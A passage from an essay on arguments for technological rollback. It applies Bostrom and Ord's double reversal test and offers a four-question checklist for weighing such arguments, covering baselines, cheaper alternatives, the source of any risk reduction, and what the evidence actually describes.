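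Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test, which takes into account the burdens of making a change. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to dull everyone's mind, and a gene therapy would exactly offset the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd, so greater intelligence was probably worth having all along.

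A supporter of a halt could face a similar case. Suppose solar storms keep damaging machines, and engineers invent better ones so that people can live as well as before. When the storms stop, the better machines will raise technology above its present level. Anyone who would not then disable some of the machines should doubt that the present level is ideal. But someone who fears the added power could consistently disable only the most dangerous machines, which amounts to a narrow restriction.

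The test has limits here. A return to 1750 is a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord say the test is less conclusive for such changes because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Technology also isn't one quantity, since a society can have more vaccines and fewer bombs. And if the hazard rate rises and then falls, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest, the world may now be near its most dangerous point, so a move in either direction would eventually make it safer.

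Wording can bias a judgement too. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, 72% of people chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 patients. Only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 would die. Readers could describe a rollback both as causing child deaths and as giving up the means to prevent them, and see whether their judgement changes.

### A checklist for arguments about rollback

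Four questions catch the most common errors, whichever side makes them.

- **What would happen without the rollback?** Comparing it with a frozen version of today's world leaves out future cures and future dangers. If progress made the baseline century worth 130 units instead of 100, the rollback in the worked case would cost 90 units and break even at 1,000 instead of 670.
- **Is a cheaper alternative missing?** An argument that offers only a rollback or disaster gives the rollback credit for safety that a restriction might provide at a twelfth of the cost. The alternative needs the same scrutiny, including its chance of failing and what happens when it ends.
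- **Where does the reduction in risk come from?** Writers often count the losses carefully and then set them against a reduction in risk that they have simply assumed. They should say which dangers would end, how soon, who would keep them away and whether they would return. An opponent who assumes that the reduction is zero makes the same mistake.
- **Does the evidence describe the past or the rolled-back world?** Historical child mortality of 47% is a fair estimate only if people also lose most of their medical knowledge. Likewise, the long survival of foragers is good evidence of safety only for people who stay foragers.
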